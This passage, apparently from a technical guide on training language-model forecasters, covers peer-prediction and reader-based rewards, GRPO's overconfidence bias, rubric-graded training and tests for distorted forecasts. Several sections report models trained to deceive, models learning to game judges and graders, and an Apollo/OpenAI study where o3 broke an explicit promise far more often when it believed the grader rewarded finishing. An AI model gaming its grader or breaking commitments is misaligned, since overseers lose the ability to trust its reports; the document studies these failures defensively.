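|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10.0 | 70% | 9.2 | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 2.9 | 56% | 5.4 | 64% |

Using the paper's abstract as the synopsis clearly helped, but about a third of GPT-4's reviews would still have outscored the human ones. These are old models, and the results are weak evidence of how well the method would separate careful from careless work by current ones. Nobody in the experiment was trying to raise the score, and Lu and colleagues leave the study of more sophisticated manipulation to later work.

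Written reasons also reveal which way a forecaster leans. If most peers expect Yes, an argument for Yes will predict their texts better than an argument for No, so a forecaster who puts the probability of Yes at 0.45 gains by arguing for Yes. If the text has to match the reported probability, this incentive distorts the probability too, as happens when mechanisms are graded in hindsight. Asking forecasters to argue both sides removes the incentive.

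*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) used a similar score to train a model. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read earns the increase in log probability. The expert can be far weaker than the participants.

Qiu and colleagues prove that universal honesty is stable, and that no other stable outcome pays any participant more, if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related. If their beliefs differ, a large and varied pool of participants and experts makes honesty approximately stable. This is consistent with Gao and colleagues' result because each participant in Qiu and colleagues' model has only one private answer and no separate cue. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems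 don't cover collusion.

The training experiment started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained to give deceptive answers to questions from mathematics, science, law and other fields. Training it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used to compute the scores had only 135 million parameters. Training on grades from a conventional 7-billion-parameter judge recovered less.

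Using a weak expert seems to have helped. It can't work out the answers for itself, so its predictions depend heavily on the text it reads, and a misleading text does more damage. Scores from an expert with 0.5 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.19 with whether an answer was correct. With a 7-billion-parameter expert the correlation was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher. For a judge of that size, the correlation was 0.24.

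The method can also fail when enough participants give bad answers. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers outscored honest ones once two participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two were deceptive, but the results were mixed when three were. If all four participants were copies of one forecaster with a bad habit, the majority would be wrong from the start.

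How well the scores track accuracy also depends on the subject. Across topics within a field, average scores correlated with accuracy at 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Questions about elections and unemployment are probably more like general knowledge than mathematics. Qiu and colleagues suggest choosing the expert by testing candidates on tasks with known answers. A designer could do this with mechanism steps that have already resolved, and should drop the method if the correlation is near zero or negative.

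### Paying for what a reader learns

A designer who will eventually see the outcome can pay for an explanation through its effect on a reader. The reader, who may be a person or a model, gives a probability, reads the explanation and gives a new one. When the question resolves, the forecaster earns the improvement in the reader's Brier reward. If the reader starts at r₀ and ends at r₁, a forecaster whose belief is q expects

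gain = (r₀ − q)² − (r₁ − q)²

For a reader who starts at 0.5 and a forecaster who believes 0.7, this gives:

| Reader's probability after reading | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0 |
| 1.0 | −0.05 |

A judge who likes confident prose would give the largest bonus to text that moves the reader to 1.0. If the bonus depends on the reader's score instead, that text lowers the forecaster's expected bonus, which is highest when the reader ends up at the forecaster's own probability, q. Unlike the judge's bonus, this one still rewards honest reporting when the text has to match the reported probability, as long as the reader takes the text at face value, because the forecaster's own score and the reader's are then both highest at q.

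Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model in this way on trivia questions with known answers. The model wrote a paragraph about a question's topic. A reader model then listed the possible answers it found in the paragraph and gave each one a probability. The writer's reward was the log score of the probability on the correct answer. They had first taught the writer to use phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance", using summaries of many of its own attempts that noted how often each claim appeared.

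The model trained on its readers' scores gave readers much better calibrated probabilities than a model trained only to include the correct answer, and those readers' answers were at least as accurate. This held for both human and simulated readers. With simulated readers, it also held for biomedical questions and biographies, which the model had not been trained on. The experiment shows that a reader's score can train a model to express the right amount of doubt. However, it used questions with known answers, and a forecaster's reward would be slower and much noisier.

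The payment is noisy. For example, an explanation that moves the reader from 0.5 to 0.7 gains 0.16 if the event happens and loses 0.24 if it doesn't. Even if 0.7 is the correct probability, this excellent explanation loses money 30% of the time. A designer would need about 84 independent questions like this one for the average gain to be two standard errors above zero.

### Choosing the reader

The forecaster optimizes the reader's final probability, which may differ from the one it reports. Suppose a cautious reader moves only halfway from 0.5 to any probability it sees. A forecaster that believes 0.7 has to report 0.9 to bring this reader to 0.7. If the designer also scores the reported probability, with equal weight, and the reader sees that number, the best report is 0.74. Band and colleagues avoided much of this problem by telling their readers to ignore what they already knew and rely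 on the text.

That instruction creates a different risk for users who do know something. Suppose the July unemployment figures have already moved a user from 0.5 to 0.7. After reading an explanation built on the same figures, the user may count them again and move to about 0.84. If 0.7 was right, this lowers the user's expected Brier reward by about 0.02. Training with several readers, some of whom have already seen the main evidence, would give the forecaster an incentive to say which facts its explanation relies on.

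A model reader can also have faults that a writer learns to exploit. The reader in Band and colleagues' experiment gave each possible answer its own probability, and these did not have to add up to 1. On a yes-or-no question, a vague text that led such a reader to give 0.9 to both answers would earn a log score of −0.105 whatever happened, compared with an expected −0.611 for an honest 0.7. Band and colleagues removed this advantage by subtracting a penalty larger than the amount by which the total missed 1. They also penalised the writer for drifting far from its starting point. Finally, they tested the finished explanations on people and on other models, which is a sensible check because a writer could learn phrases that sway only the model it trained with.

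### False reasons that leave the reader in the right place

Reader scoring rewards the reader's final probability, regardless of how the reader reached it. Suppose the real reason for a forecast of 0.7 is that the number of graduates is rising. An invented story about factory layoffs that also leaves the reader at 0.7 earns the same 0.04, as does a text that says only "I estimate 70%".

The designer can narrow this gap by showing the reader the forecaster's probability at the start and rewarding the explanation only for its effect on the reader's answers to related questions. Suppose one related question is whether youth unemployment will fall by November, once the new graduates have found work. The forecaster puts the chance at 80%. Its true explanation moves the reader from 0.5 to 0.8, for an expected gain of 0.09. The story about layoffs suggests lasting trouble and moves the reader to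 0.3, for an expected loss of 0.16.

The forecaster must not have access to the related questions while it writes, or it can list a probability for each one and leave out the reason. The competing explanations must also imply different answers to those questions. Where no such question exists, as with the two stories about layoffs and share prices, the false explanation still gets the same reward as the true one.

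## How to train a forecaster on accuracy and reasons together

A reward changes a language model only through a training algorithm, and one popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), turns a proper scoring rule into an incentive to exaggerate. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model answers the same question several times, a program scores each answer, and the algorithm makes answers like the better ones more likely. To compare the answers, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Standard GRPO then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are.

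The division harms a scoring rule, but subtracting the average does not. Ye and colleagues prove that the subtraction leaves the average direction of training unchanged and only makes the steps slightly smaller.

### How dividing by the spread causes overconfidence

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.70, and the model submits 0.70 in one attempt and 0.75 in another. The table shows how much higher the reward is for 0.75 than for 0.70, before and after the division.

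| Outcome | Chance | Brier reward for 0.70 | Brier reward for 0.75 | Lead of 0.75 | Lead after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.7 | −0.0900 | −0.0625 | 0.0275 | 2 |
| It doesn't | 0.3 | −0.4900 | −0.5625 | −0.0725 | −2 |
| Average | | −0.2100 | −0.2125 | −0.0025 | 0.8 |

The Brier reward deters exaggeration because the occasional loss is much larger than the frequent gain. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards makes the loss and the gain the same size. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers, the normalized reward depends only on which one scored better. In this example, the bolder answer scores better 70% of the time.

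Larger groups have the same problem. If the model's reports cluster around p, raising a report changes its Brier reward at a rate of 2(1 − p) if the event happens and −2p if it doesn't. Weighted by q and 1 − q, these two pushes balance at p = q. But the spread of the group's rewards is proportional to 1 − p if the event happens and to p if it doesn't, so dividing by that spread cancels those factors. The upward push becomes q and the downward push 1 − q, whatever the current report. Reports then drift towards 1 when the belief q is above 0.5, and towards 0 when it is below. The log score has the same problem, because the division removes the size of its penalties too.

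Ye and colleagues derive the probability that such training aims at. For a yes-or-no question with closely clustered reports, their formula becomes

target = qp / (qp + (1 − q)(1 − p))

If the belief is 0.70 and the model reports it honestly, training pushes the report towards 0.84. Once the report reaches 0.84, the target rises to 0.93 and then to 0.97. On questions with more than two answers, the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one answer to another.

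Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, showed the drift with a toy model and 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own fixed chance of Yes. Under standard GRPO, the model ended up giving 1%, the lowest available probability, in every category with a true chance below 50%, and 99%, the highest, in every category with a true chance above 50%. They also trained a small Qwen model to predict whether suppressing a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. Its calibration error was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Both versions were on the right side of 50% about equally often, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

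They trained with the log score and showed by simulation that the Brier reward has the same bias. Ye and colleagues confirmed this by training on real forecasting questions. Their Brier reward, summed over all possible answers, averaged −0.763 with the division and −0.673 without it. About half of that gap came from unreadable forecasts, which were more common with the division. But when they trained with the log score instead, unreadable forecasts were rare either way and the gap was just as large.

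Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, saw the same effect on questions from Polymarket. With the division, 39.3% of a model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. The overconfident model gave one event a probability of 1 after writing "unless I'm missing something". Removing the division made some answers drift between English and Chinese or into gibberish. The researchers added penalties for both and a small bonus for explanation quality. They made these changes together and also trained on far more questions, so we can't tell from the results what the explanation bonus did.

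The remedy is to leave out the division or use an algorithm without it. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for example, compares each answer's reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward, and it produced well-calibrated models in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments.

Dividing by the standard deviation also means that λ no longer limits the bonus. Suppose four attempts all report 0.70, so they earn the same Brier reward, and a judge grades two of the rationales 0.6 and two 0.7. If λ is 0.02, the total rewards differ by 0.002. After the division, each attempt scores one unit above or below the average, as it would if λ were 20. Training therefore depends more on the judge as the model's probabilities become more consistent across attempts.

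Rewards for agreement can have no effect even without the division. If two attempts agree and earn the same bonus for it, subtracting the average bonus from each leaves zero.

### What accuracy alone can teach

A developer has to know what a model learns from the score alone to judge what a reward for reasons adds. In their 2026 comparison of scoring rules, Turtel and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 resolved questions about news events, once for each of five strictly proper rules. They left out the division and kept everything else the same. The rules were the log score, the Brier reward, the spherical score and two from the beta family. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 50%. The table shows results on 965 other questions. A token is a word or part of a word.

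| Training reward | Average Brier reward | Calibration error | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | −0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Log | −0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | −0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | −0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

Honest reporting maximizes the expected score under all five rules, yet the trained models were not equally calibrated. Beta(8,8) gave the weakest result, probably because of the rule's shape. Its curvature at a report of 0.1 is about 1/1,300 of its curvature at 0.5, so it barely penalizes errors on unlikely events, and fewer than three in ten of these questions resolved Yes. If a bonus were added to this rule, the rule would also do almost nothing to stop it from distorting reports near 0 and 1.

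Most of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since each rule had only one training run. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier runs three times. The log runs had a lower average calibration error, 0.043 against 0.066, but the two groups overlapped in accuracy.

Average answer length ranged from 363 to 2,692 tokens across models, even though training neither rewarded nor penalised the reasoning. The longest answers came from the least accurate of the trained models. So if rationales grow after a developer adds a rubric, the rubric may not be the cause. Only a control run trained on the score alone can show whether it is.

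Rewarding accuracy can also improve a forecaster's research. Ye and colleagues rewarded their agent only for accuracy and valid output, then gave the articles it had found to several models that couldn't search. All of them forecast better with these articles than with those the untrained agent had found, by 0.011 to 0.016 on the summed Brier scale. The trained agent's skill at turning the same articles into probabilities made a larger difference, about 0.06.

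They also had the agent forecast the same event on several dates before it resolved, which turned 1,028 outcomes into 3,965 scored forecasts. Training on several dates per event instead of one raised the average Brier reward from −0.668 to −0.626, with the largest gains on forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. Letting the agent carry notes from one date to the next didn't help, possibly because the agent wasn't rewarded for notes that improved later forecasts.

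### DeepForecaster: training on reasons without outcomes

The best evidence for rewarding reasons comes from a model trained on a judge's grades instead of outcomes. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, wanted to avoid waiting weeks for questions to resolve and to avoid rewarding lucky guesses. They had examined 150 research transcripts on 30 Polymarket questions and found that forecasts with reasoning errors came true about as often as forecasts without them. Thirty questions are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

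Their system, DeepForecaster, is a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that works in segments. When it finishes a line of research, it writes a summary of its current probabilities and reasons, the evidence, the searches so far and what remains to be checked. The software then deletes everything except the question and the summary, and the model continues from there. This lets the judge grade one short segment at a time instead of a very long transcript.

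The judge, a larger model called GLM-5.2, grades each segment on five aspects: search, evidence, inference, probability and summary quality. Each aspect has three criteria worth 0, 1 or 2 points, and the average becomes a reward between 0 and 1. A segment gets −1 instead if it contains an invented or untraceable fact, a distorted summary, a leaked outcome or an invalid probability, or if it drifts to a different event or date. The judge is told not to give credit for length, self-praise, rubric vocabulary or the number of searches.

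Chai and colleagues first taught the model to work in segments by having it imitate 4,730 examples. GLM-5.2 had screened these for invented facts, but they weren't selected for correct forecasts. They then trained the model with rubric rewards on 680 more questions, once with PPO and once with GRPO. For comparison, they used the same rubric for versions that worked in one continuous transcript. The table gives average Brier rewards on 229 questions from ForecastBench and 126 from Polymarket.

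| Model | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript, no rubric training | −0.198 | −0.221 |
| One transcript, PPO | −0.197 | −0.238 |
| One transcript, GRPO | −0.179 | −0.162 |
| Segments, no rubric training | −0.192 | −0.162 |
| Segments, PPO | −0.151 | −0.147 |
| Segments, GRPO | −0.176 | −0.160 |

The segmented PPO version had the best Brier reward of any system tested on both sets, ahead of much larger models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On Polymarket it still trailed the market price, at −0.134. The segmented PPO model gave one side a chance above 90% on 26 questions and was right every time. That is consistent with good calibration, though if each forecast had a 95% chance of being right, all 26 would be right only about a quarter of the time.

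The improvement on ForecastBench, from −0.192 to −0.151, is probably real. If the difference between two models' rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.2 across questions, the standard error on 229 questions is 0.013, and the gain is about three times that. Related questions, such as temperatures in the same country on the same day, would make the true uncertainty larger. The Polymarket gain of 0.015 is smaller than its standard error, which is about 0.018 under the same assumption.

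The rubric's share of the gain is harder to determine. PPO and GRPO used the same questions and the same judge, and their results on ForecastBench differ by 0.025. Without segments, PPO did not improve on ForecastBench and got worse on Polymarket, while GRPO improved on both. The versions without segments also skipped the imitation stage, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of working in segments.

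Market prices may explain part of the improvement. One criterion rewards a probability supported by a base rate, a market price or an explicit set of scenarios, and the judge accepts market odds as evidence. On a question about whether a television character would say "leprechaun", the GRPO version raised its forecast from 4% to 94% after finding information about the show and a high price on Polymarket. Looking up a price is sensible, but a model that has learned to do so may improve less on questions without a market. Chai and colleagues didn't report a test with prices hidden.

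Answers grew by 14% with PPO and 24% with GRPO, mostly through extra reasoning, despite the instruction to ignore length. Given the variation in the five-rule comparison, this growth doesn't prove padding, but the extra reasoning didn't reliably help. Between the GRPO version's first and last summaries on ForecastBench, its average confidence rose from 70% to 75%, while its Brier reward fell from −0.176 to −0.183.

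### When a defensible probability is an honest one

DeepForecaster was rewarded for probabilities that a judge found defensible. The judge was not allowed to make its own forecast. It checked whether the probabilities followed from the evidence presented, whether DeepForecaster gave a basis for their size, and whether any changes were proportionate to new information.

Suppose that, for a given set of evidence, the judge finds a probability j most defensible and deducts the squared distance from it. A forecaster that earns only this grade reports j, whatever it believes. If it also earns the Brier reward, and the grade has weight λ, its best report is

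p = (q + λj) / (1 + λ)

With a belief q of 0.70 and a j of 0.60, the forecaster reports 0.69 at a λ of 0.1 and 0.65 at a λ of 1. The report is honest only if j equals q. Random errors by the judge don't distort the report, because the forecaster can only aim at the average j. Consistent errors do distort it, and so does evidence that the judge can't see. A forecaster that has correctly noticed something unusual but can't document it scores higher by moving its report toward the conventional number.

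This kind of reward can still improve a forecaster whose judgment is worse than the judge's. The untrained Qwen model was more than 80% confident in 42% of its Polymarket forecasts, and only 77% of those were right. Penalizing extreme probabilities that lack a basis would help correct this overconfidence. After training, the model scored −0.147 on the Polymarket questions, better than the −0.174 GLM-5.2 scored when answering them itself, although GLM-5.2 worked without segments. This may be because it is easier to spot an unsupported probability than to produce a good one.

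In practice, a judge with a three-point scale will give full marks to a range of probabilities. If that range is 0.55 to 0.75, the rubric gives the forecaster no reason to choose 0.70 over 0.60. Adding even a small Brier reward makes honest reporting the best choice for every belief inside the range. A forecaster with a belief of 0.90 still gains by reporting 0.75 if the extra marks outweigh the 0.0225 it loses in expected Brier score, so the range should be wide and the marks should carry little weight relative to the Brier reward.

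Chai and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for grading segments. Their ideal rubric would reward each segment by the amount it raised the forecaster's expected final reward. Training on that rubric would point in the same direction, on average, as training on outcomes, but with less noise. An appendix extends the argument to imperfect rubrics, which still give a more accurate update as long as their error is smaller than the reduction in noise. For example, if the typical noise is 10 units with outcomes and 6 with an ideal rubric, an imperfect rubric gives the more accurate update when its error is below 4.

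That comparison covers a single update, so it makes the rubric look better than it would over a long training run. Averaging 100 independent updates would cut the outcome noise from 10 to 1, but a consistent rubric error of 3 would stay at 3. The experiment's rubric also differs from the ideal one. Its judge can give full marks to a competent segment that finds nothing new, while the ideal rubric would give that segment about zero. The experiment is therefore better evidence for DeepForecaster's reward than the theorem is.

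### Keeping the two rewards apart

A developer who has outcomes and a judge can try to stop the judge's grade from influencing the probability. The simplest approach is to assign credit by token, as Ma and colleagues did for answers and confidence ratings. The scoring rule is used to train only the tokens that state the probability, and the grade is used to train only the tokens of the rationale.

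This separation is incomplete if the judge sees the probability, because the rationale comes first and influences the probability. If the judge favors bold forecasts, training will reinforce rationales that lead the model to make them. Hiding the probability from the judge prevents this. The model can then learn to discount an overconfident rationale when it reports its probability, because the probability tokens are rewarded only for accuracy. Alternatively, the model can reason in an ungraded draft, submit its probability, and write the graded explanation last. Training on explanations could still change its forecasts indirectly, because the same model does both tasks. Using a separate model for the explanations avoids that.

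A reward meant for the forecast can also change the reasoning. In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate a team's chance of winning during American football games. Rewarding it for the result of each game corrupted its written reasoning, because a single result is a noisy signal. They replaced the result with the share of past games that teams had won from similar positions, and masked the gradient so that the forecast reward could no longer adjust the reasoning tokens. The masked version's forecasts still followed from its reasoning. A version that gave its probability without written reasoning was as well calibrated as the betting market.

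Few political or economic questions have thousands of similar precedents, so the replacement reward won't work for most of them. The mask will, but because it keeps the forecast reward from affecting the reasoning, the model can't learn from that reward which arguments lead to accurate forecasts.

In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculated the rewards for mathematics solutions separately and added them at the end. Their judge ties each rubric item to a step, so a good step in a failed solution can still earn credit. In a sample of 1,000 solutions, half of the steps in wrong answers were correct, and 18% of the steps in right answers were wrong. The method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy by 3.6 points compared with using one overall rubric grade. On one competition set, it also cut the share of solutions with repeated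 rewriting and rechecking from 48% to 27%.

Xie and colleagues overstate their case when they write that no answer can raise its overall standing by gaming the rubric. The rubric part still counts towards the total, and more than a quarter of the solutions still looped. Dividing the rubric part by its own spread also makes it about as large as the part for correct answers, although they describe it as bounded. They divide the part for correct answers by its spread too, which doesn't cause the drift towards certainty in mathematics because the right answer there doesn't vary by chance. A forecaster's developer could borrow the separate calculation and the credit for each step, but should skip both divisions and cap the rubric part at a small fixed value.

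OpenAI has tried a different kind of separation, which it calls confessions. After answering, the model writes an account of whether it followed its instructions. It earns a separate reward for the honesty of that account, and admitting a fault doesn't lower the reward for the answer. After submitting its record, a forecaster could likewise state which pages it opened and whether it had settled on a number before searching. The developer could check both statements against the log of searches and draft probabilities. A judge would still have to assess statements that no log can confirm, and the model could learn to confess whatever that judge expects.

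### Models that learn to please the grader

Separate rewards limit what a judge can teach a model directly, but the model may still learn a more general habit of working out what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for this habit. Pleasing the grader looks the same as pleasing the developer when the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the researchers gave models opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards and what the developer wants.

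Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described an automated grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

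| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. Across 14 coding tests that used harmless style choices, models also followed the grader's preference more as training went on, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. The trend was stronger on some tests than on others. In a separate experiment, an open model that had learned to cheat on its tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preference by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

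None of these tasks involved forecasting, and the o3 results come from a single training run. If the habit does carry over, a forecaster trained on a judge's grades could change its probabilities, with no further training, when it predicts that a new judge will favor bold forecasts. A proper scoring rule rewards honest probabilities, so tailoring forecasts to it is harmless. The risk is therefore greatest on questions that will never resolve, where the model may expect its reward to depend only on a judge's opinion. If no judge has ever graded the model's probabilities, training has rewarded them only for accuracy.

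## How to detect a distorted forecaster

A forecaster can become less honest while its scores improve. Suppose training raises the average Brier reward from −0.190 to −0.170, mostly through better research, while a bonus moves every report five percentage points away from the forecaster's belief. The distortion lowers the average reward by only 0.0025, which is easy to miss beside a gain of 0.020.

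The designer therefore has to test for distortion directly. The easiest check compares reports with each other and requires no outcomes. A second check compares reports with outcomes and requires hundreds of resolved questions. The most demanding check changes the evidence and reruns the forecaster many times.

### Compare reports with and without the bonus

One test is to collect forecasts on the same questions with and without the bonus, then subtract one probability from the other. If the bonus appears only in the forecaster's instructions, the same model can produce both forecasts from different prompts. If the forecaster was trained on the bonus, the comparison needs a second model trained in the same way on the scoring rule alone.

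The number of questions required is

questions = 7.84 × (standard deviation of the differences / shift)²

The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no shift. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, detecting a shift of 0.05 at these rates takes about 32 questions.

That standard deviation is realistic. In *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. The standard deviation of its forecasts on a question averaged 0.08, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.11. Averaging four runs of each version would halve the standard deviation of the difference.

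The same shift takes much longer to detect from outcomes. An event with a 70% chance either happens or doesn't, so its outcome, scored as 1 or 0, has a standard deviation of 0.46. The table shows what it takes to detect a shift from 0.70 to 0.75.

| Method | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Compare the two versions' reports | 32 |
| Compare reports with how often the events happen | 660 |
| Compare the two versions' Brier rewards | 2,600 |

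The last figure uses a formula from *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), which calculates how many questions a forecaster needs to show that it beats the market price. If the forecaster reports p, the market price is b and the event's probability is q, the difference between the forecaster's and the market's Brier rewards has variance 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². When q is 50% and the forecaster and market differ by 15 percentage points, detecting an advantage of 0.02 takes 348 questions, and detecting one of 0.01 takes 1,392.

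Liptay and colleagues report a smaller detectable difference for their benchmark, Bench to the Future 2, which they say detects differences of 0.004 on 1,417 questions. This isn't directly comparable with Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's figure, which requires an 80% chance of detection. The narrowest 95% interval that Liptay and colleagues give for the difference between two forecasters is about 0.0045 either way. Even for that pair, the true difference would have to be about 0.006 to have an 80% chance of being detected. A distortion of five percentage points on every question worsens the average score by 0.0025, so it would probably go undetected on both benchmarks.

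An average can also hide a few large distortions. Liptay and colleagues point out that a Brier difference of 0.010 could come from a change of 10 percentage points on every question or 50 points on one question in 25. By the same arithmetic, a difference of 0.0025 could come from five points on every question or 50 points on one in a hundred. The records with the largest changes are therefore worth reading.

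A bonus can distort forecasts even when the average shift is zero. If the judge likes decisive forecasts, the forecaster will raise reports above 50% and lower those below it, and the two shifts cancel out in the average. The designer should therefore count movement away from 50% as positive and movement towards it as negative. To determine which side of 50% each forecast starts on, the designer should use a run without the bonus that is separate from the one used as the baseline for measuring the shift. If the same run were used for both, a forecast that was high by chance would seem to move back towards 50%, which would hide part of the shift.

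### What this comparison misses

A shift shows that the bonus changed the forecasts, but it might have done so by leading the model to better evidence. Giving both versions the same articles and turning off their search tools rules this out. This control matters because research can affect accuracy. In Liptay and colleagues' tests, the Opus model had a better average Brier reward when it searched for itself (−0.131) than when it worked from another system's summaries (−0.153).

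Bench to the Future 2 helps here because both versions can search its fixed collection of web pages from October 2025. It only suits models whose training data ends before then. Liptay and colleagues noticed that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, seemed to have information about later events.

The comparison also can't reveal distortions that both versions share, such as the exaggeration that comes from dividing rewards by their spread. It only covers cases where both versions give valid forecasts. When Ye and colleagues tested that division, they compared two models on the 3,064 of 3,188 forecasts for which both gave valid output. A designer making this kind of comparison should count the invalid forecasts separately, in case the bonus makes them more common.

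Consistency checks on related questions, like the earlier check for mechanisms, can also be run before outcomes are known. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes conflicts between related forecasts as normal for language models, which forecast each event separately. These conflicts are therefore evidence that the bonus is distorting forecasts only if they become more common when the bonus is offered.

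Checking whether forecasts for competing outcomes add up to 100% can reveal exaggeration. If three candidates have chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, moving each forecast ten points away from 50% gives 70%, 20% and 0%, which add up to 90%. Asking for the chances of both Yes and No on a single question wouldn't reveal it, since exaggerated forecasts of 80% and 20% still add up to 100%.

### Why trained models need several training runs

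Testing two trained models on more questions measures the difference between them more precisely, but it doesn't show that the bonus caused the difference. Two training runs with the same reward can also produce different models, because chance affects the order of the training questions and the answers the model tries.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a 35-billion-parameter model that its developers trained three times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points across the runs, larger than the effect of any change they tested to the data or training method. With only three runs, the estimate of that standard deviation is imprecise, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points.

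Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's guide to reinforcement learning, gives the number of runs needed for each version:

runs = 7.84 × 2 × (standard deviation between runs / shift)²

With Verma's typical standard deviation of 0.05, detecting a difference of five points takes 16 runs of each version, three points takes 44, and two points takes about 99. Few developers could afford that many runs of a large model.

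Those figures are for accuracy, and average reported probabilities may vary less between runs. In the three-run experiment, the average length of the reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words while accuracy varied. If the average reported probability has a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs, the formula gives three runs of each version to detect a five-point shift, though four would be safer with so small a sample. A developer can estimate this standard deviation by first training the version without the bonus several times.

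Repeated testing is a poor substitute for more training runs. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of small agents that navigate a grid world, calculated how many runs it would take to detect a five-point gap between two designs. Testing each trained agent three times instead of once reduced the number only from 43 to 36, because most of the variation came from real differences between the agents. A developer who trains each version once can show that the two models differ, but not that the bonus caused the difference.

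### Plot calibration by the size of the bonus

Once enough questions have resolved, the designer can check whether reports match outcomes less well where the bonus was larger. The designer first divides the forecasts into groups with few and many citations, or with low and high judge scores, and then plots the reported probability against the share of events that happened for each group. Calibrated forecasts lie near the diagonal. The direction in which a group departs from the diagonal suggests what the bonus rewards.

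| If the bonus favours | The plot should show |
|---|---|
| Decisive forecasts | Events given 80% happen less often than that, and events given 20% happen more often |
| High probabilities | Events happen less often than reported across the whole scale |
| Cautious forecasts | Events given 60% happen more often than that, and events given 40% happen less often |

Suppose a forecaster puts a set of events at 80%, and they happen 80% of the time when the record has few citations but 70% of the time when it has many. A bonus for each supporting page could produce this ten-point gap. Detecting it would take about 290 resolved records near 80% in each group, and detecting a five-point gap would take about 1,090 in each. To get that many, most designers will have to combine records from across the probability scale, again counting movement away from 50% as positive.

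A difference between the groups doesn't prove that the bonus caused it, because some questions attract more sources. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied a forecaster whose prompt included news articles. It answered 86% to 94% of questions correctly when the articles mentioned the right answer, and 26% to 33% when they didn't. Records with many citations may therefore come from questions that the news had nearly settled. The designer should make the same two plots for the version without the bonus and check whether the gap between the groups is larger with the bonus. The judge must also grade every record before the outcome is known, or hindsight will affect how the records are grouped.

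Repeated answers to one question share an outcome, so they don't count as separate evidence. Turtel and colleagues sampled five forecasts per question and kept all five together when they calculated confidence intervals. Recorded outcomes can also be wrong. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), which describes the questions behind Bench to the Future 2, reports that the automated system confused Yes and No on two of 100 checked questions. If 2% of recorded outcomes were reversed, events with a true chance of 95% would seem to happen about 93% of the time, and an honest forecaster would look slightly overconfident. Later filtering removed questions that seemed likely to have this problem.

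Because calibration is a weak measure on its own, the designer should also split the average Brier reward into three parts:

Brier reward = refinement − calibration penalty − uncertainty in the questions

Refinement measures how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. In Liptay and colleagues' study, the sum for the Opus agent was roughly 0.073 − 0.005 − 0.199 = −0.131. An agent built on Grok 4.20 had a smaller calibration penalty, 0.003, but a refinement of only 0.039, and was the least accurate of the four agents.

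The split helps a designer tell two kinds of damage apart. If a bonus shifts every report by five points, the calibration penalty rises by about 0.0025 and refinement stays the same. Refinement falls if the bonus draws effort away from research. An extreme bonus can also lower refinement by making the forecaster report 100% for events it believes have different probabilities.

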